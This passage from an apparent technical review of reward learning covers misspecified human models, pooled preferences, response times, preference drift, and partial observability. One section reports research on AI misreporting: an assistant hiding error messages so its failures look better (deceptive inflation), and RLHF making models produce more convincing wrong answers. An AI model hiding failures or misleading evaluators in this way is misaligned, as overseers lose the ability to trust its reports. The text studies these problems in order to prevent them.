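No behavioural model will be exactly right, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even small errors can do large damage. One of its results concerns the discount factor, the weight a person gives to a reward that comes one step later. A reward function might include a bonus of 90 for entering some state and a penalty of 100 on the next step. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty counts as 90 at the time of entry, so the two cancel and don't affect behaviour. A system that assumes a factor of 0.9 therefore cannot determine whether they are part of the reward function. But if the person's factor is really 0.91, the bonus and penalty together are worth −1 per visit. A bonus and penalty a thousand times larger would also cancel at 0.9, but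 at 0.91 they would be worth −1,000.

Even a very small mistake about the discount factor, or about how actions change the environment, can make the learned reward almost unrelated to the true one. Skalse and Abate had presumed in their 2022 paper that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to similar policies. Discount factors are also hard to measure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, cites a large body of evidence that people do not apply a constant discount factor.

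These proofs show that a badly wrong reward function could fit the behaviour, but not that a system would learn it. A method that prefers small or simple rewards would probably leave out a bonus and charge that don't help explain the behaviour. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a case in which a tiny error in the model leads to a large error in the reward, but it requires the person to behave oddly at exactly the actions that the system happened to observe. Under assumptions that exclude such cases, they prove that

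average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence of assumed from actual behaviour

where c measures how sharply behaviour singles out one reward function. Halving the divergence halves the limit. The team tested this in grid worlds with simulated biases and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Ten people played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers changed the behavioural model from near-perfect play towards the way people actually played, the error in the inferred reward shrank.

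The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits best, which rules out the undetectable bonus and charge. Their experiments also left only one number to infer, either the reward for reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad. Reward models for chatbots can have billions of parameters, so assuming that only one setting fits best is much less safe. But a chatbot scored on a single complete answer has no later steps to discount, so mistakes about discounting should mainly affect systems that learn from long sequences of human actions. A more pressing problem for chatbots is that one reward model learns from many people.

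### Pooling many people's choices

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what day it is or which instructions they were following.

Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Everyone picks the answer they value more, without error. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, even though A is worth 0.6 on average and B is worth 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns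 to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need them.

With more than two answers, the reward model does not simply follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if developers compare all pairs equally often, the reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the votes against the others. It follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. When the loss is as low as possible, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and outputs with more predicted wins have higher scores. Here is the same example with a third answer, C:

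| Answer | Value to 60% of people | Value to 40% of people | Average value | Average share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| C | −1 | 5 | 1.4 | 20% |

Adding C to the comparisons moves B above A to first place in the fitted reward model's ranking, because everyone prefers B to C. The model now predicts that people will choose B over A about 58% of the time, although they actually do so 40% of the time and their opinions of A and B haven't changed.

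In this case the reversal happens to put the answer with the highest average value first. If the 60% valued A at 10 instead of 1, A would have the highest average, at 6. Nobody's choices would change, so the reward model would still put B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank outputs by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has, because comparisons show which answer each person prefers but not by how much.

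Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's share of the votes would fall to 40% and A would come first.

Pooling people's choices does no harm if hidden context independently adds the same kind of random variation to the value of each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model then ranks outputs by average value. This condition fits momentary carelessness better than lasting differences in what people need. Average value is also not always the right standard, because it can give a small group with extreme preferences a great deal of influence.

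To detect hidden context, the team proposes distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each output a range of possible scores, each with a probability. If people disagree about an output, its range stays wide however much data the developers collect. The team tested the method on comparisons collected by Anthropic, half labeled for which answer was more helpful and half for which was less harmful. The reward model's training data did not indicate which standard applied to each label.

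The researchers then took prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, and paired a harmful answer with a safe one for each prompt. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. A distributional model did so in 13.4% when each answer was judged by a score near the bottom of its predicted range. The distributional model was 66.2% accurate in judging helpfulness, and the standard model 68.2%. One version of the method also estimated that the text itself accounted for 53% of the variation in scores for the mixed data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone. The method can therefore help reveal when a dataset mixes different standards.

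The improvement came from scoring answers cautiously rather than by their average. When the same distributional model ranked answers by average score, it placed the harmful one higher in 32.1% of pairs, more often than the standard model did. These tests measured only how the reward models ranked answers, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave. Distributional learning also cannot recover information that comparisons do not reveal. In the table above, it would give the same result whether the majority valued A at 1 or at 10.

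### Regret and response times

A better account of what people are comparing can recover some of the lost information. Christiano's team assumed that people judge two clips of behaviour by the total reward in each. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) suggests that people judge by regret, which is how much worse the actions in a clip are than the best available ones. Suppose a robot starts five steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2. After the first clip, the robot can still reach the goal with a total reward of −5, the highest possible, so the regret is zero. After the second, it needs seven more steps, for a total of −9, so the regret is 4. Most people would prefer the first clip, but a model based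 on total reward predicts an even split. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar example.

Knox and colleagues found that the regret model matched people's choices better and produced better reward functions. It is harder to use because the system must recompute the best behaviour each time its estimate of the reward changes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the simplicity of total reward as one reason researchers still use it. The regret and total-reward models agree if both clips start in the same state and continue to the end of the task, as two complete answers to the same prompt do. The regret model should therefore help more with robots and other agents than with chatbots that give single answers.

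Response times can show how much people care, because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a running total of evidence starts at zero and moves towards the better option at a speed equal to the gap in reward, with random fluctuations along the way. The person chooses when the total reaches an upper or a lower boundary. If one ignores the times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out. With boundaries at ½ and −½, the times and choices together give

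reward gap = ½ × average choice / average response time

where picking one option counts as 1 and picking the other counts as −1. With a gap of 5, a person picks the better option more than 99% of the time and takes about 0.1 units of time on average. With a gap of 50, the choices look almost the same, but the average time is 0.01.

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained models to infer a new person's preferences from a few example choices, without retraining. They used GPT-2, a small language model, and tested it on simulated people whose preferences differed from those in training. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on these people, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% on people similar to those in training. They also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. With 16 example choices, adding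 response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% on participants left out of training.

Sun and colleagues' proof covers only a simplified one-layer network, though they describe this kind of adaptation as fundamentally impossible from choices alone. If a single person's choices follow Bradley–Terry, how often they pick each option reveals the gap. The choices can therefore contain this information even if that network cannot extract it.

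The formula above works for people who share a reward function. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to an anonymous group whose members have different preferences. It derives a weight for each response time so that a person's choice times its weight equals, on average, that person's own reward gap. Averaging these products over the group then gives the average gap, even if each person makes only one choice. In the first example, with enough people, this would correctly put B ahead of A by 3.4. On simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later rewards, the method kept improving with more data, while a method that used only choices stopped improving at a fixed level of error.

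This fixes the problem with Borda count, but it assumes that everyone has the same boundary, the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing. Otherwise, a hasty annotator will seem to have strong preferences and a careful one will seem nearly indifferent. Comparing two long chatbot answers also takes reading time, which may vary much more than the time spent deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but neither they nor Sun's team tested the methods on chatbot answers. The standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times.

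### What people click on and what they say they want

Recommender systems often learn from behaviour that people do not intend as a judgement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied Twitter, which ranked tweets by how likely users were to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

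The tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisanship and hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 each. They also made users feel worse about their political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected, but earlier experiments at Twitter had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the platform. A system that learned only from users' behaviour would therefore have scored the ranking as a success.

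The team also built a timeline from the tweets that users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with users' existing views. The study shows that clicks and survey answers can disagree, but it cannot show which is closer to the true reward. Answering a survey is also behaviour, and people may give answers that make them look good. Trusting survey answers over clicks is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to add.

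### What a better static model can repair

A better static model can correct errors when researchers know what form they take. If people judge clips by regret or look only a few steps ahead, developers can build this into the behavioural model. Hong's results suggest that even an imperfect correction will often help. Developers can also reduce the damage from pooling by recording who made each choice, which standard they used and how long they took. For a chatbot that gives single answers, these records would probably help more than a more elaborate theory of human planning.

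No static model can determine from behaviour alone which of a person's actions are mistakes. Developers have to make an assumption about this, but they can state it openly and check whether the people concerned agree. They also have to decide how to combine conflicting preferences. Developers may learn from response times that 40% of people care ten times as much about an answer as the rest do, but not whether the minority's stronger preference should outweigh the majority's.

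Changes over time pose a different problem. A static model can take the day of the week as an input if someone's preferences follow a weekly pattern. But if a person's choices in June contradict those they made in March, a distributional reward model would treat the contradiction like a disagreement between two annotators. It would give the answer a wider range of scores without indicating that the March choices may be out of date.

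## Evaluators who see only part of what the system did

Preferences are hard to infer even when people know what they are choosing between, and often they don't. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand had grasped it. They did want the hand to grasp the ball, so the error was in their beliefs about what had happened rather than in their preferences.

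Such mistakes become more likely as systems do more of their work where evaluators don't see it. A ChatGPT user can rate an answer without having seen the web pages it was based on, and few people read every line of a long log.

### Training for appearances

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) changes one assumption of RLHF. The policy still has access to the full state, but the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log or a camera image. The evaluator forms a belief by assigning a probability to each history that could have produced those observations. It then compares two sets of observations by their expected return (total reward) under that belief, with the usual Bradley–Terry randomness.

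Suppose a log fits two histories, one worth 10 and the other worth 0, and the evaluator thinks the first is 70% likely. The evaluator will then value either history at 7. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so the reward model learns to score both at 7. Training therefore favors the policy with the highest apparent return, whatever its true return.

An evaluator's ratings would match the true values on average if the evaluator knew exactly which policy was acting and reasoned perfectly about it, because overrated and underrated histories would cancel out. Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic. The policy also keeps changing during training, so an evaluator's beliefs about it can easily be out of date.

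### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a history is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaged over the histories that a policy produces,

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a larger overestimation error and a higher apparent return. Such a policy gains in training by looking better than it is. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

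A policy shows overjustification if it has a smaller underestimation error, and so gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but has a lower true return. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work. The advisor is better informed, but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

The main theorem assumes that each history always produces the same observations. It concerns two policies, one that is best under the true return but not the apparent return, and another that is best under the apparent return but not the true return. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. This is because it has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, which, by the equation above, is possible only if overestimation has increased or underestimation has decreased. The same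 result holds for direct preference optimisation. The theorem doesn't establish how often the two kinds of best policy differ, or how much true return is lost when they do.

### An assistant that can hide its errors

In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs a piece of software, which is worth 1, and can then try to install a second. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the second installation, so that a failure leaves the same log as not trying. The user dislikes hidden failures, so they subtract 6 instead of 5. The table gives the true and apparent returns in two cases. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention the second installation.

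| Policy | True return (50% chance of success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent return | True return (10% chance of success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first installation | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try the second, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try the second, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the assistant should try the second installation openly. A visible failure gives a total of −4. If the log doesn't mention the second installation, the assistant either stopped, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who considers these equally likely would value the log at −2. Hiding a failure therefore makes the outcome look 2 points better while making it 1 point worse, which is called deceptive inflation, and training selects the policy that hides errors.

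In the second case, the installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But the evaluator is now so suspicious that stopping looks terrible to them. Training therefore leads to overjustification, where the assistant chooses the open attempt, which usually fails but leaves a log that rules out a hidden failure.

More suspicion would solve the problem in the first case, because training no longer favors hiding errors once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds five in six. In the second case, no level of suspicion would lead training to the right policy. A hidden attempt leaves either the same log as stopping or a record of success, so on average it always looks better than stopping. The evaluator needs information that the log doesn't contain.

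### Working back from mistaken judgements

If designers knew what the evaluator believed, they could treat the feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. Approval of the robot hand would then count as approval of grasping the ball, not of being in front of it.

A second example shows how this can recover the true return. The log doesn't record successful installations unless the assistant turns on extra messages, which the user would rather not see. A success without these messages is worth 5 points more than stopping. When the log is silent, the evaluator is 90% confident that the installation succeeded, so a silent log looks 4.5 points better than a known decision to stop. Standard RLHF would credit those 4.5 points to an assistant that never tried. A system given the 90% figure can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to get the correct value of 5. It also needs the value of stopping,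 which it can work out from the other logs if the return is a sum of rewards for individual states.

This doesn't work in the first example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks these two kinds of success are equally likely, their choices reveal only the average of the two values. Adding 1 to the value of a success with suppressed messages and subtracting 1 from that of an open success wouldn't change those choices, but in the table's first case it would make hiding errors the better policy, by 3.5 to 3.0.

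Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. Apart from a constant, it consists of every change to the return that a reward function on states could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator observes. Without further assumptions, no amount of feedback can reduce it. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in one of those three, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. In another constructed example, some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

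The method also depends on an accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred return. These errors grow as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous. In the second example, where the evaluator is 90% confident, a system that assumed 80% would infer a value of 5.6 instead of 5. But if the evaluator were only 1% confident, a silent log would look just 0.05 points better than stopping, and a system that assumed 2% would infer 2.5 instead of 5.

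Nobody could write down a person's probabilities for every possible history, and people don't think in such terms. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs by features, such as how correct or how readable a program is, and assume that the person values each feature separately and adds up the results. Suppose an evaluator believes that every program they see is either both correct and readable or neither. Their feedback then reveals only the combined value of the two features. Feedback on one program that they believe is correct but unreadable would separate the values, even if the program actually has a bug. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

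Designers would still need to know what the evaluator believes about each observation. Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model can replace the exact one if it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the exact one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. Greater flexibility makes the second condition harder to meet, because a model with more features needs more varied feedback to determine their values. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, but have not tested the idea.

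### When the system doesn't know what happened either

These methods assume that the system knows the true state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) drops that assumption. The hidden state might include a user's goals or how the user understood an answer. The system learns a POMDP from past interactions, uses it to estimate a belief about the hidden state from the history of observations, and fits a reward model to preferences between these beliefs.

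An error in the learned POMDP affects the belief at every step, and Bayesian updating can amplify it. Zolnouri and Cayci prove a limit on the result for finite models with a particular exponential form. Let k₁ be the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two current states, given the same action. It is 1 if the current state makes no difference to the next one. Let k₂ be the corresponding overlap for the observations that two states produce. If

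α = (1 − k₁) × (4 − 3k₂)

is less than 1, then

average belief error ≤ B × [e₂ + (1.5 − k₂) × e₁] / (1 − α)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the learned parameters for state changes and observations, and B caps the size of the model's features. The belief error is the share of probability that is misplaced. With k₁ = 0.8, k₂ = 0.5, B = 1 and parameter errors of 0.01, α is 0.5 and the limit is 0.04, however long the interaction lasts.

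They then assume that the reward is linear in known features and bound the error in the estimated reward by the sum of three terms. The first comes from the finite number of comparisons and shrinks as that number grows. The second comes from errors in the beliefs, and the third from a correction that keeps the estimate stable when the data are uninformative. More comparisons do not reduce the second term, because reducing it requires a better model of the hidden state.

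The condition on α excludes some important cases. If an agent deletes a file, the file stays deleted, so the next state depends almost entirely on the current one and k₁ is close to zero. The condition then fails unless the observations reveal almost nothing about the state. The guarantee therefore suits situations where the effects of past states fade quickly, not those where hidden changes last. Zolnouri and Cayci also assume that people's choices reflect the beliefs the correct model would give them, so their result covers cases where the system misjudges the situation, but not cases where it has misled the evaluator.

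### Experiments with human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The judges earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

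Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The table also gives the share of outputs that judges approved on questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
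| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the first model argued more consistently for wrong answers, and judges found its invented evidence more persuasive. When the team trained directly on correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled judges far less often.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and finds serious problems with the question-answering experiments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. The policy could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model could not check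 it, so the policy's main way to increase its reward was to sound persuasive.

The critics reran the experiment that used the general reward model, but they used a newer language model that reasoned before answering and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore account for most of the gain, but they aren't the only reason the original pattern disappeared. The critics did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two experiments.

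A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that many developers shorten their training texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. Some human judges do work this way, but a developer who had the passage would have little reason to hide it from the reward model. The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers after this training, but they are weak evidence that well-run RLHF would have the same effect.

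The programming experiment is stronger evidence, because its judges could test the programs. Its training code also shortened about a third of the prompts and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward came from two simple tests rather than a learned model, although it agreed with human judgements almost as well as the judges agreed with one another.

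*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in the wording of answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications and true but misleading statements. These counts don't measure whether readers came to believe anything false.

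### Showing judges more

One response is to give evaluators better tools. In the installation example, an automatic record of suppressed error messages would let the evaluator tell a hidden failure from a decision to stop. Every apparent return would then equal the true return, and training would find the best policy in both cases. The rerun with full passages also supports this approach, since accuracy improved greatly once the reward model was given the evidence.

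A tool helps evaluators only if it reveals the errors that training has favoured. Wen and colleagues found that judges typically exposed a faulty program from the original model with their first test. After RLHF, some faulty programs passed all of a judge's three to five tests, even though judges spent slightly longer on these programs. The training reward had favoured programs that pass simple tests, and people under time pressure tend to write simple tests. The benchmark's own tests, about 34 per problem, still caught the errors.

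Other forms of assistance include AI-written critiques and debates between models, but Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested these on subtle, misleading errors. Their own test of another tool, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, is a reason for caution. The detector was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

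Evaluators could also ask the system what it did. This helps only if the answers are honest, and Lang and colleagues say that reliably extracting what a system knows is an unsolved problem. Their theorems don't cover systems that report on their own work, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the balance is growing. An independent record of the system's actions is safer because the system doesn't write it.

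Full records take time to read, so developers may have to choose between many quick judgements and a few careful ones. The bound on the value of comparisons by Aouad and colleagues suggests that the careful ones may be worth the extra time. In the earlier example with pM = 300, a tenfold cut in comparisons lowers the limit on the gain only from 3.6 to 2.9 standard deviations. Quick judgements of misleading logs can also do harm by training a policy to hide its failures.

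## How preferences change, and how a reward model can follow them

Even a careful judgement based on a complete record can go out of date if the person's preferences later change. Preference drift is change in what a person wants that the AI system did not cause. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not account for when people made their choices, so a reward model fitted to a year of comparisons averages over any change during that year. How much this matters depends on how much people's preferences change, which is hard to measure because people also make inconsistent choices when their preferences have stayed the same.

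### Asking the same question again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, life years to be gained and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the facts and swapped the patients' positions so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

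When people saw the same pair repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average. Answers were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less steady when the considerations were evenly balanced.

Random choice could produce these figures even if nobody's preferences changed. Under Bradley–Terry, someone with fixed preferences picks the lower-scoring option 6% of the time if the score gap is 2.75, and 20% of the time if it is 1.4. But such randomness should make a person's answers differ as much between sessions two days apart as between sessions eight days apart. To test this, the team fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choices on new pairs. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak, at −0.12,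 but it suggests that some people did change how they decide.

The team then divided participants at the median in two ways, by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and by how well their session models agreed. On both measures, 147 people were in the stable half and 153 in the unstable half. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points, although it did worse than the individual networks in every group. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict inconsistent answers. A more telling result is that in three of four tests, networks trained on one session of people unstable on both measures got worse the further ahead they had to predict.

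These results don't show why people changed. Participants who answered consistently came to rely more on whichever fact they considered most important. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they believed after judging a hundred cases. A developer would want to ignore the fatigue and respect the considered view, but both produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people for their reasons. That would help, but the reasons people give may not be accurate. In the study, the most consistent participants relied on few facts but reported that more had influenced them.

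Paid annotators raise the same problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work may alter which answers annotators reward. If these effects are independent and centred on the annotators' usual preferences, they average out. But if working conditions push most annotators the same way for months, the reward model learns the shift. This is a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because preference datasets often include the time of each judgement but rarely the annotator's workload, breaks or earlier tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends periodic audits and calibration tasks for labels that change over time. Repeating some comparisons with the same annotators, as in the kidney study, would at least show whether their standards had changed.

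### Preferences that form during the choice

Psychologists have argued, more radically, that answers are unstable because people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one. The classic evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), in which 173 students saw pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal expected values and chose the bet in each pair they would rather play. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

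A person who prefers the safer bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. Yet 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Overall, students reversed 83% of their choices of the safer bet in this way, compared with 6% of their choices of the long shot. Carelessness or a change of mood during the hour would have produced reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. When choosing between two bets, people have no such starting point and give more weight to the odds. Consistent with this, students priced the long shots an average of $3.56 above their expected value and the safer bets 7 cents below.

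In a later version, 14 students played for real money. The experimenter explained at length why an honest price was in their interest, reminded them of their earlier answers and let them reconsider. They still reversed 56% of their choices of the safer bet, compared with 11% of their choices of the long shot. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews many attempts by economists to make the effect disappear. It persisted with larger stakes and clearer instructions, but two teams eliminated it in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. People can apparently form consistent preferences with enough practice and feedback, but annotators who compare chatbot answers seldom find out how their choices turned out.

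The reward a model learns therefore depends partly on the form of the question. Developers could fit different rewards to the same people on the same day, depending on whether they collected comparisons or numerical ratings. Collecting more of both would make the conflict clearer but would not resolve it.

Other changes depend on timing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people give extra weight to immediate rewards, which economists call present bias. Suppose someone values any delayed payment at 70% of its amount, however long the delay. Offered $100 in twelve months or $120 in thirteen, they compare $70 with $84 and choose the $120. A year later, the choice is between $100 now and $120 in a month, which is worth $84 to them, so they take the $100. A fixed formula that includes the delay predicts both choices, so a reward model could represent them without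 being updated. The formula does not determine whether an assistant should act on the person's earlier choice or their later one.

Choosing can also change what people want. After a choice, people often rate the chosen option higher than before and the rejected one lower, and according to Kanwal and Tran this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Some of this shift would appear even if the preference had not changed. If a person gives two posters the same rating and then picks one, they probably liked that one slightly better all along, and a second rating is likely to reflect it. An experimenter has to subtract this part of the shift before concluding that the choice changed the preference.

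### Stable tastes in changing circumstances

By contrast, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and accumulated experience. For example, someone may listen to more classical music every year without a change in taste, because listening builds the ability to appreciate music, so an hour of it now provides more of what the person always wanted. Stigler and Becker objected that a change in tastes can explain any behaviour after the fact, so it predicts nothing.

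Their own stable-taste account risks the same fault if nobody can measure the circumstance that changed. It becomes testable once that circumstance is named. For example, a user might ask an assistant for brief answers in March and long ones in June. If a deadline explains the March requests, another deadline in September should bring them back, and other users should also want brevity under deadlines. If the user still asks for long answers in September, either their taste or some other circumstance has changed, and the stable-taste account needs independent evidence of that other circumstance.

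The two views imply different repairs to a reward model. If circumstances explain the change, developers should add the deadline to the model's inputs and keep the comparisons from March, which will be useful again. If tastes changed, those comparisons are out of date, and developers should give them less weight. Carroll's team anticipated a similar proposal to treat a person's state of mind as part of the situation. That proposal works best for conditions that recur and that a developer can record. Preference reversals are hard to explain on either view, because the bets, the prices and the person's income stay the same while the person's ranking changes with the question asked.

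### Tracking a moving preference

When developers cannot identify the circumstances, they can model drift statistically. The simplest model treats a preference, such as how strongly a person favours long answers over short ones, as a hidden quantity that changes randomly over time and that each judgement measures with noise. For example, the noise in one judgement might have a variance of 1, and the preference might take a random step with a variance of 0.01 between judgements.

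After 100 judgements, one could estimate the current preference by their plain average. The noise adds only 1/100 to the expected squared error. Drift adds much more, because the average describes where the preference has been. A step taken just after the 40th judgement makes 40 of the 100 judgements out of date, so it moves the average away from the current preference by 40/100 of the step. Adding up all the steps gives

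error from drift = 0.01 × (1² + 2² + … + 99²) / 100² ≈ 0.33

The total is about 0.34. A tracking filter does better by giving more weight to recent judgements. After each one, it computes

new estimate = old estimate + g × (latest judgement − old estimate)

To find the best g, let e be the expected squared error after an update. The next step of drift raises it to e + 0.01. The best way to combine an estimate that has this error with a new measurement whose variance is 1 leaves an error of (e + 0.01)/(e + 1.01). In the long run this equals e, so

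e² + 0.01e = 0.01

which gives e ≈ 0.095. The best g is also 0.095 here. The weight of each judgement then halves after about seven later ones, and the latest 30 judgements carry 95% of the total weight. Collecting judgements for longer cannot push the error below 0.095, because the preference moves as fast as the new judgements reveal it.

Tracking makes the estimate less accurate if the preference was constant. The table shows the expected squared error after 100 judgements for a constant preference and for a drifting one. It includes a sliding window, which averages only the latest judgements. The window covers 17 judgements, the best length for this rate of drift.

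| Method | Preference wanders | Preference is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 judgements | 0.338 | 0.010 |
| Average of the latest 17 | 0.111 | 0.059 |
| Tracking filter with g = 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.050 |

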